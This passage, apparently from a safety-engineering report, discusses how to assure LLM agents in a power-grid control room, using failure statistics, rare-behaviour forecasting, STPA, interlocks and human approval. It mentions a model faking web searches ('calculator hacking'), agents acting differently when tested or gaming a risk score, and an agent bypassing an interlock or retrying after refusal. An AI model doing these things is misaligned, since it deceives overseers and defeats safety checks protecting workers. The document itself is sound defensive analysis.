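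This premise also affects how much weight to give favorable test results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This is reassuring about real work to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way there.

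Hours in real service avoid most of the problem if the agent already had the authority it will have later. If staff approved every order during those hours, and the agent's instructions said so, the record is closer to that of a long test. Where the company still has to use tests, it can take requests from real logs and use the real tools' formats. It can then compare how often the agent does something common, such as asking a crew for clarification, in tests and in service. If the agent asks 60 times in 1,000 test requests and 30 times in 1,000 similar live ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the test results should not count toward the claim about service. Matching rates would be encouraging, but they would be little evidence of how the agent handles rare requests, including the ones where a crew is still on the line.

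## Estimating the failure modes not yet seen

Tests and operating records cover only failures that have already happened, but the rate at which new failure modes have appeared so far gives some indication of how many remain undiscovered. The car industry already has a standard that calls for developers to show that the set of undiscovered failure modes is small.

### What ISO 21448 asks about the unknown

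ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that road vehicles can create without any malfunction. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist and brake hard on a motorway. The camera and computer both work as designed, but the design cannot distinguish the picture from a person. A language model that misreads a crew's message fails in much the same way, since no part of it has broken.

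The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For the control-room agent, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The only crew on a line reports that it has finished | Two crews share a line and one reports that it has finished |
| Unknown | Wording nobody has tested, which makes the agent ask for help | Wording nobody has tested, which the agent wrongly takes to mean "finished" |

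*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the steps to release. Developers identify the hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any step, they change the design. After release, they keep looking for new hazardous scenarios and put any they find through the same process.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes two conditions for release: the remaining risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. An agent that was safe on average but regularly misread one contractor's messages would fail the second condition.

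The chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario must be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), risk depends not only on the number of hazardous scenarios but also on how often each one occurs and how much harm it does, so a developer could eliminate half of them and barely reduce the risk.

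### The Good–Turing estimate

A 1953 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, who developed an idea of Alan Turing's, gives one way to put a number on "sufficiently small". Suppose a naturalist has caught 400 butterflies and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of butterflies caught. Any butterfly in the collection would have been new to the other 399 only if it was the sole member of its species, so the share of such butterflies estimates how often a catch is new to a collection of about this size.

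Suppose the control-room agent handles 40,000 trial requests and fails 400 times. Staff sort the failures into 60 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. About 12 in 400, or 3 percent, of the next failures will be of a new kind. New kinds of failure will therefore occur in about 12 of every 40,000 requests, or 3 in 10,000, which is five or six a year at the agent's workload.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 such kinds. A general-purpose upper bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of observations and the confidence level. For 400 failures and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 25 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 28 percent, or about 51 failures of a new kind a year.

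The estimate also assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the trial requests and that the agent stays the same. The second assumption fails if the model is replaced or if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested.

Staff must also agree on what counts as a new kind of failure. The estimate would be 100 percent if they treated all 400 failures as unique, since each kind would be seen only once, and zero if they put every failure under "misread the request". *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it.

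The main limit of the estimate is that it measures how often new kinds of failure will occur, not how severe they will be. The SIL 1 ceiling allows the agent one dangerous order in 208,000 requests. Over that many requests, the agent would produce about 62 failures of kinds not seen in the trial. It could meet the ceiling only if at most one of these endangered a crew, and the trial provides no information about what share would. Counting only dangerous failures does not help much. If the trial had none, the Good–Turing estimate for dangerous kinds would be zero, but the 3/t rule would still allow a rate as high as one dangerous order in about 13,000 requests, or more than one a year.

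### When to stop testing

Testers who check their results every day and stop as soon as the results look good will sometimes stop during a lucky run. An ordinary 95 percent bound does not account for this, but Li and colleagues have developed one that stays valid however often testers check the results.

Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 3 requests in 10,000 lead to a new kind of failure. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets before each request that it will not lead to one. If the gambler stakes everything each time, a request without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.0003, and a request with one wipes out nearly all of it. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000 or higher, the odds do not favour the gambler, who has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the rate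 is lower. This takes about 10,000 consecutive requests without a new kind of failure, the same as under the 3/t rule. With smaller stakes, the money grows more slowly, but an occasional new kind of failure does not wipe it out. The actual method averages over many stakes and starting points, so it needs somewhat more requests.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had grouped into 538 kinds. At the start, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15 percent. It fell slowly, and testers needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it was below 10 percent. The bound held throughout testing in 97.3 percent of 1,000 simulated rounds, slightly above the guaranteed 95 percent.

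Judging the sessions is a large part of the cost. By having an imperfect automatic judge label most sessions and obtaining true labels only for a random sample, the testers needed 896 true labels instead of 3,045, but they had to run 8,943 sessions. That could suit the control-room agent, whose trial requests cost little to run but take staff several minutes each to judge.

### Koopman's heavy tail

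Testing a system and fixing the failures found reduces the unknown risk quickly only if that risk comes from fairly few failure modes. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and a developer who tests it for a billion miles, fixing every surprise found. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each will turn up about ten times, and with luck the developer will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up only once in 100 billion miles. The test then reveals about 1 percent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very many rare events together make up a large share of the total.

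The same could be true of the control-room agent. Suppose new kinds of failure occur in 3 of every 10,000 requests, and the company runs 400,000 more trial requests, about 22 years of the agent's work.

| | 30 kinds left, each occurring once in 100,000 requests | 30,000 kinds left, each occurring once in 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of failure before the extra trial | 5.48 a year | 5.48 a year |
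| Kinds that the trial reveals | 29 or 30 | about 120 |
| New kinds of failure after the company fixes them | 0.1 a year | 5.45 a year |

A rule that allowed release once developers had fixed every known failure would treat these two agents alike. The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish them because it depends on how many kinds of failure turned up exactly once in the extra trial. That number would be only about two with 30 kinds left, but nearly all of the 120 with 30,000 left.

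A sound stopping rule sets a threshold for new kinds of failure in advance and allows release only when the upper bound of the estimate falls below it. The rule should also specify when to give up on further testing. If the estimate hardly moves while developers keep fixing the failures they find, more testing will not make the agent ready, and the company would have to give it a narrower job or limit the damage an unfamiliar failure can do.

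Testers also should not reuse the same trial requests after each fix. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that rerunning a simulation until the system passes shows only that the system has none of the faults that simulation can find.

Whether LLM agents have a heavy tail is an empirical question. The 538 kinds of failure in the coding sessions suggest that coding agents do, but handling switching requests is a narrower job. Koopman's arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes one kind of failure. Teaching a general model to ask about second crews might correct many misreadings at once, including some that nobody has seen. But retraining could also introduce new failures, or fail to correct the old one. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo, a robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. He adds that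 a surprise may be a new combination of ordinary things, such as a person holding a stop sign instead of leaning on its post. Similarly, the agent could misunderstand a message even if it knows every word in it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

So far each request has counted as either a success or a failure. A language model can provide more information, because a request it handled correctly may still have had a measurable chance of going wrong. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, showed on small models that two methods could estimate probabilities too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values.

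*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extended forecasting to commercial models. For each test query, the Anthropic team measured the probability that the model would produce a given harmful output, even if it had not done so. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose with the number of queries. On a suitable scale, the rise is often close to a straight line, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

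Suppose the riskiest of 100 switching requests has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a dangerous order, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a chance of about 1.7 percent. The control-room agent would handle 100,000 requests in five and a half years.

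Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, some as small as 100 queries, the forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. In most tests the target was one specific sentence, whose probability a model's owner can calculate directly. A dangerous switching order could take thousands of forms, so the company would have to estimate its probability by running each request many times.

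The forecast also requires test queries that resemble later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that it can be badly wrong if the test omits a rare and risky kind of input. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and in one example with 250 test prompts it was too low by a factor of about 60.

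A sample of the control-room agent's requests can miss rare, difficult cases. If one in every 10,000 requests involves two crews working on the same line when only one has finished, a sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such case. A trend fitted to that sample would then describe only the easier requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its rare failures follow the line used to forecast them more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts and by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

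OpenAI takes a more direct approach. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts for three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might remove.

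For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better where rates changed substantially, which is when a company most needs a forecast. The replay would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release that introduced it, so it can find at least some new failure modes as well as estimate the rates of known ones. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

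Two other methods from 2026 reach rare failures by making them more common:

- Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal values to make it less safe, sample from the altered version and correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version, it counts as one-thousandth of a reply. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but only someone with access to the model's internals can do it.
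- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They keep the tenth of their prompts that produce the most extreme replies, try variations of those and repeat. Three such rounds reach behaviour that occurs about once in 1,000 prompts, and further sampling at that level reaches rarer behaviour still. With 3,700 prompts, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, writes more than 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in reply to about one prompt in 4,300.

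The prompts in the second method are artificial strings of text, and using a different source for them changed some estimates by as much as a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in service. Their rarest result is still nearly 50 times more frequent than the SIL 1 ceiling allows. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which include this ceiling, but its experiments include a single-layer model, which is much simpler than an agent that writes switching orders.

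### Starting from the harm

Analysts can also work backwards from an accident. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed after her work on the Therac-25, begins with the losses people want to prevent and identifies the conditions that could lead to them. It then examines each command that a person or machine can give, and asks how that command could cause such a condition. For the control-room agent, the loss might be the death of a crew member, and the condition a live line with people working on it. A command to a switch can be unsafe in four ways:

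- The agent does not give the command when it is needed. For example, it never opens the last switch that isolates the line.
- The agent gives the command when it is unsafe, such as closing a switch while a second crew is still working.
- The agent gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as removing a safety earth before the crew has left.
- The agent stops too soon or continues too long. It might abandon an order halfway and leave the line connected at one end.

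The analysts turn each answer into a constraint, such as "no switch may close while any crew holds an open permit". This constraint covers every misreading that would lead the agent to close the switch too early, including those nobody has imagined. STPA provides information about severity, which the Good–Turing estimate lacks, but it gives no frequencies. ISO 21448 names STPA as a way to find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies it to an autonomous vehicle.

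*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an LLM-based tool that helps engineers write safety analyses. The analysis treats the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as parts of one control system. It found hazards such as a model call that nobody logs, a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its errors, and a tampered system description that steers the results. The developers turned these findings into 29 principles and linked each one to a specific point in the code that enforces it. Most of these hazards arise in the parts of the system around the model, where engineers can write firm rules. Because the tool writes documents and does not operate equipment, the trial is only indirect evidence of how well STPA would work for the control-room agent.

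STPA can also miss failure modes, because it covers only the losses and commands that the analysts list. Suppose they list every switch the agent can operate but forget that it can also send messages to crews. The agent could then tell a crew that a line is dead when it is live, and no constraint on the switches would prevent a resulting accident.

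## Interlocks and human approval

A constraint such as "no switch may close while any crew holds an open permit" protects people only when something enforces it. If a separate mechanism enforces it reliably, the safety claim can rest on that mechanism instead of the control-room agent, as Braband and Schäbe propose. Engineers often use this approach to admit components that nobody can certify. It stops the dangerous action itself, whereas a limited impact designation keeps the worst outcome small.

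### A complex proposer and a simple checker

An interlock is a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks an unsafe action whatever the main system commands. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when someone opens the door. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the term for devices that prevent a hazardous action whether an operator or a control system orders it.

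In the 1990s, control engineers developed a fuller version called the Simplex architecture, which let them upgrade the software of a running control system without trusting the new version. An unverified, complex controller proposes each action. If the action would take the equipment outside safe limits, a simple decision module hands control to a verified but lower-performing fallback. *GURU* (2026) traces the architecture's use in flight control and spacecraft, and proposes a similar design for AI agents in engineering and operations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same pattern because evidence gathered before release cannot guarantee that a learned system will behave only as its developers anticipated.

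In the control room, the agent would write the switching order, and the interlock would compare each command with the register of open work permits. If a command failed the check, the fallback would leave the switch as it was and pass the request to staff.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a safety claim can rest on the checker alone. Before each decision, the checker must calculate a set of permitted actions that very probably contains nothing unsafe. The agent must have no way to act outside that set, and a certified fallback must take over when it tries. The probability of an accident is then at most the sum of three others:

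- the probability that the checker's information about the equipment is ever wrong
- the probability that the check itself goes wrong, which is zero if it is a fixed calculation that always applies the rule correctly
- the probability that the safety analysis behind the design, including the fallback, does not hold.

Suppose the first is 1 percent a year for the control room, the second is zero and the third is 0.1 percent. The total is 1.1 percent a year, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is within the SIL 1 band. This limit holds for any model, even one that deliberately proposes dangerous orders, so it would still hold after an overnight model update, even though the update would reset the agent's operating record.

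### What the checker needs

The interlock needs accurate information about who is on the line. If its only source is the agent's summary of the crews' messages, it may receive the same information when both crews have finished as when one is still working. Wan and colleagues prove that no decision rule can make up for this missing information. Let α be the probability that the interlock permits an order while a crew is still working, β the probability that it blocks the order after both have finished, and δ how different its information is in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then α + β + δ is at least 1. With identical information, an interlock that never permits the unsafe order must always block the safe one. If δ is 0.9 and the company wants at most 5 percent of safe orders blocked, the interlock will permit at least 5 percent of unsafe ones.

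The remedy is information that does not pass through the language model. For example, each crew leader could carry a key, and the interlock could keep the line dead until sensors showed every key back in its rack.

The interlock also needs a rule that covers every unsafe case. The permit rule does this only if everyone at risk holds a permit, so it would not protect a surveyor who walked onto the site without one.

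The interlock has to finish its check before the command takes effect, and the fallback has to be safe at whatever point the agent has reached. Refusing the first step of an order changes nothing, but if the interlock refuses step 12 of 20, it might leave a hospital on a single supply. It should therefore check the whole order before the first step, then check each step again as conditions change.

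Finally, the agent must not be able to alter or bypass the interlock, whether by editing the permit register, changing the rule or sending commands by another path. If one command in 50 bypassed the interlock and the agent issued a dangerous order once in 1,000 requests, one request in 50,000 would lead to an unchecked dangerous order, about four times the SIL 1 ceiling. Wan and colleagues also warn against a rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence. The agent's suggestions can safely be used to remove actions from the permitted list, but must never be used to add them.

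### Why coverage matters most

Suppose the agent issues a dangerous order once in 1,000 requests, or about once every 20 days, which is far too often for it to work alone. Suppose the interlock fails to block one dangerous order in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous order reaches the switches once in a million requests. Now suppose the interlock's rule does not cover 5 percent of dangerous orders, so it never blocks them.

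| Agent and interlock | Dangerous orders that reach the switches | Compared with the SIL 1 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock recognises every kind, misses 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 requests | one-fifth |
| Interlock does not recognise 5 percent, misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | 1 in 19,600 | 10.6 times |
| Same gap, but the interlock misses only 1 in a million of the rest | 1 in 20,000 | 10.4 times |
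| Same gap, misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest, but the agent errs a tenth as often | 1 in 196,000 | 1.06 times |

Making the interlock's hardware a thousand times more reliable would barely change the result, and an agent ten times better would still narrowly fail to meet the ceiling. The company should therefore spend most of its effort on the interlock's coverage, the share of dangerous orders it recognises.

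Coverage is also much easier to test than the agent. If the agent gives a dangerous order once in 1,000 requests, the agent and interlock together meet the SIL 1 ceiling as long as the interlock misses, for any reason, at most one dangerous order in 208. By the 3/t rule, blocking 625 different dangerous orders without a miss would show this with 95 percent confidence. Without an interlock, the agent would have to handle 625,000 requests without giving a dangerous order to show that it met the same ceiling. Staff could write the test orders or alter real ones, and try them on a copy of the interlock disconnected from the grid.

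The test orders must resemble the agent's actual mistakes, because the 5 percent gap depends on the agent as well as the interlock. If a new model made different mistakes and the interlock missed 20 percent of its dangerous orders, one request in 5,000 would send a dangerous order to the switches. Wan and colleagues' guarantee still holds when the model changes because it requires every permitted action to be safe, whichever actions the model tends to choose. Engineers should therefore treat each unblocked test order as a reason to extend the rule, and repeat the test when the model changes.

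An agent that keeps trying after a refusal makes any gap in the interlock more dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten does is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Dangerous orders would then reach the switches about once in 2,500 requests. The increase is smaller if the attempts are similar, and there is no increase if the interlock would treat them all alike. The company can avoid the problem by sending a request to staff after the first refusal, a stricter version of the monitor that Acmena describes for railways.

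Every refusal should also be logged. HSE recommends that protective systems indicate when they have been called on to act, and the Therac-20's fuses did this by blowing.

### Common-cause failure

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that whatever misleads the agent does not also mislead the interlock. Suppose a clerk closes the wrong permit in the register. The agent reads that the crew has finished and orders the line back into service. The interlock reads the same entry and permits the order, so both have worked as designed. If this happened once in 100,000 requests, it alone would bring the failure rate to about twice the SIL 1 ceiling.

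HSE asks companies to look for anything a protective system shares with the control system, including sensors, power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures, and to define how they will keep the two independent. Putting the equipment in separate rooms helps against a fire but not against a design fault, for which HSE suggests using different technology, manufacturers or software. *GURU* cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a fault shared by every copy of the same digital control software.

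A second language model would make a poor interlock because different models tend to fail on the same questions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) add in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that every checker in such a system reads the same plan. They suggest basing the final physical check on a model of the equipment that shares no parameters with the language model. In the control room, the keys and the switches' position sensors would provide similar separation.

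### Functions without a complete rule

For some functions, nobody can write rules that block every harmful output. A hospital can block doses above a maximum and drugs to which a patient is allergic. But the agent in PhysicianBench that mistook one adrenal disease for another recommended a drug suited to the disease it had named, so such rules might well have allowed it. A rule could have caught the error only if it had included the right diagnosis, which was the agent's task to find. If a hospital's rules blocked 60 percent of harmful recommendations, they would reduce the harm by a factor of only 2.5.

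*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that change cloud computing systems. A gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but whether a change does what people need remains a matter of probability.

Incomplete rules can still block many bad actions. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM advice for industrial plants and judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. An agent might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor, then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds the agent's authority. The method checks whether the record is complete, the evidence valid, the hazard understood, the action permitted and the simulated result acceptable. Failing any of these checks disqualifies a proposal, however well it does on the others. If the evidence is poor, "hold", "verify" and "escalate"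 count as valid answers.

A hospital could use that last idea, since an agent with the wrong diagnosis does little harm if it asks for another test. But people still have to write the rules for each site and judge the proposals that pass, and the first release covers only one reactor and one distillation column.

### How much credit a human approver deserves

Officials often call for human oversight of AI, and control-room designs usually include it. In Choi, Jain and colleagues' *eGridGPT* (2024), a language model suggests actions, a simulation tests them and the operator decides. The paper's stated reasons are that the model is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its suggestions automatically. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room.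 GridOptions also leaves the operator in full control. These arrangements establish who is responsible, but not how often the operator would catch a bad suggestion.

Chemical plants and fuel depots have quantified human reliability for decades using layer of protection analysis. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after the 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield depot, explains the method. Analysts multiply the frequency of an initial fault by the probability that each safeguard fails. If filling a tank goes wrong once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and a shut-off valve fails one time in 100 when needed, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years.

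HSE's typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system is one failure in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may be able to claim one in 100, but no better. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the alarm and the operator together must meet the standard for safety instrumented systems if the company claims to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that companies' credits for alarms range from none to a factor of 100.

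Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain what earns the factor of ten. The person must not be the one whose error started the event, because the fatigue or confusion behind that error may persist. Analysts can then use the figure without further calculation if:

- the person has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act
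- written criteria and instructions say what to do
- a critical response does not depend on several people
- the person can see whether the action has worked.

The company must also train every shift and record the results of drills. It must audit the arrangement, typically after one year and then every five years. Even so, HSE's laboratory noted that it is difficult to establish whether operators remain as reliable as originally estimated (HSL, 2016).

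If human approval cut the control-room agent's dangerous orders by the full factor of ten, the rate getting past the flawed interlock would fall from one in 19,600 requests to one in 196,000, just short of the SIL 1 standard. But approving an order is harder than answering an alarm, because an operator who hears an alarm already knows that something is probably wrong, while a dangerous order looks like the hundreds of good ones before it. Reviewing 50 orders a day for 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours of staff time, which might cancel much of the benefit of having the agent.

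### What professionals do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag. Several experiments have measured the first kind of error by planting mistakes in AI advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category:

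| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of all cases, compared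 with 90.5 percent for the other half. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians given errors were right in only about 62 percent of the altered ones.

Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked people to identify something, showed them AI advice and let them change their answer. Cadets at the US Military Academy switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of a model's responses. They usually noticed these hallucinations while working with the model, and they made fewer errors overall with its help. However, the 6.5 percent is based on the cardiologists' own reports,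 so it would not include any hallucinations that they all missed.

These experiments make it hard to assume a factor of ten. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly, although some of those errors would have happened without any advice. The tasks and error rates differ too much for a company to take a figure for its own approvers from these experiments.

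### Rare errors, many orders

The planted errors in the two medical experiments were far more common than real ones would be. Between 30 and 50 percent of the altered sets were wrong, so an alert reader might have grown suspicious. If one in 1,000 of the control-room agent's orders were dangerous, five approvers sharing the work would each see one about every 100 days. If the interlock removed most of these orders first, each approver would see one only about every five years. A better interlock therefore gives approvers less practice at catching the dangerous orders it misses.

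Heavy workloads add to the problem because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. An approver with 30 orders waiting after a storm would have a similar reason to approve them without checking.

The most useful remedy is to give the approver information that doesn't come from the agent. An approver who sees only the agent's summary, "both crews finished", cannot tell that one crew never reported. The screen should show the permit register and the crews' own messages, and a phone call to the second crew would be better. Explanations written by the agent are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when they make checking the answer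 easy compared with doing the task unaided.

*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they decide before seeing its answer. The approver could list every crew on the line from the register before opening the agent's order. This would take 100 minutes a day for 50 orders at two minutes each. The cadets also gave their own answer first, which may partly explain why they so rarely followed wrong advice.

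Warnings about particular cases may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on how three other language models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two aids together, so it does not show which helped. In the control room, a green light could also do harm if the other models misread the same message.

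Planting faulty orders gives approvers practice and measures how well they notice errors. If the company planted one a day, each of the five approvers would see one every five days. An approver who caught 29 in a row, which would take about five months, would show with 95 percent confidence a miss rate of at most one in ten. Showing a rate of at most one in 100 would take 299 in a row, or about four years. The interlock's log of refused orders would be a good source of realistic examples, but the company should add kinds that the interlock does not recognise, since approvers have to catch those.

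### The case for several layers, and the objections

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check is enough for an LLM agent, because the information needed to judge its actions arrives at different times. They describe a robot that must visit three residents' rooms before 15:00. Before it sets off, a first layer can check the plan against the instructions and reject a visit during rest hours. A second layer needs current information about the building, such as a medical procedure under way in one room. A third must monitor the robot's movement and stop it if someone steps into its path. For the control-room agent, the corresponding checks would cover the order, the state of the grid and permits, and each switching step.

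They note that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a safety benchmark, and that the agents did much worse on behaviour (30.4 percent) than on content (68.4 percent). They say these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it.

An interlock and an approver guard against the same error, so both must fail before harm occurs, and their failure probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. Bensalem and colleagues' layers each guard against a different error, so a failure in any one of them can cause harm, and their failure probabilities add up. If each of three layers works 99 percent of the time, the whole system can be guaranteed to work only 97 percent of the time. Guaranteeing the SIL 1 ceiling without assuming independence would require each of three equally reliable layers to fail at most once in 625,000 requests.

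Showing that through trials would take nearly 1.9 million failure-free requests for each layer. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the usual statistics do not apply directly, because each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. They also acknowledge that the company would have to estimate the probabilities again after replacing the model. Their guarantee is weaker than Wan and colleagues', which holds for any model but requires a checker with a sound rule and accurate information. A company could use statistical estimates only for the first layer, which has to interpret language, and fixed rules for the other two.

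Some critics would rather train the model itself to behave safely. Bensalem and colleagues regard training as complementary, because a certifier needs something separate from the model to examine. Three checks in sequence may also be too slow for equipment that must react within milliseconds, but the delay matters little in the control room, where switching orders take minutes.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt the Simplex pattern to LLM agents as an open question, since these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The problem is more serious for clinical advice, where the reasoning is most of what needs checking, than for a command to a switch, which an interlock can block regardless of the reasoning behind it. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical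 Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring, and inadequate human oversight, in all four fields they surveyed, including power systems.

The last objection is that a set of layers that blocked every action would be perfectly safe but useless. Bensalem and colleagues' guarantees don't cover how much work gets done. If the control-room interlock wrongly refused one order in five, staff would have to handle ten extra requests a day by hand, and managers would come under pressure to loosen the interlock's rule.

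## What governments and standards bodies now ask of AI in critical infrastructure

Since late 2025, governments and standards bodies have published more criteria specifically for AI. Some are procedures, which are steps a company must complete and document, but more are principles, which give an aim and leave the rest to judgement. None sets a numerical threshold that the control-room agent must meet, although the European Union requires companies to set their own.

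### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

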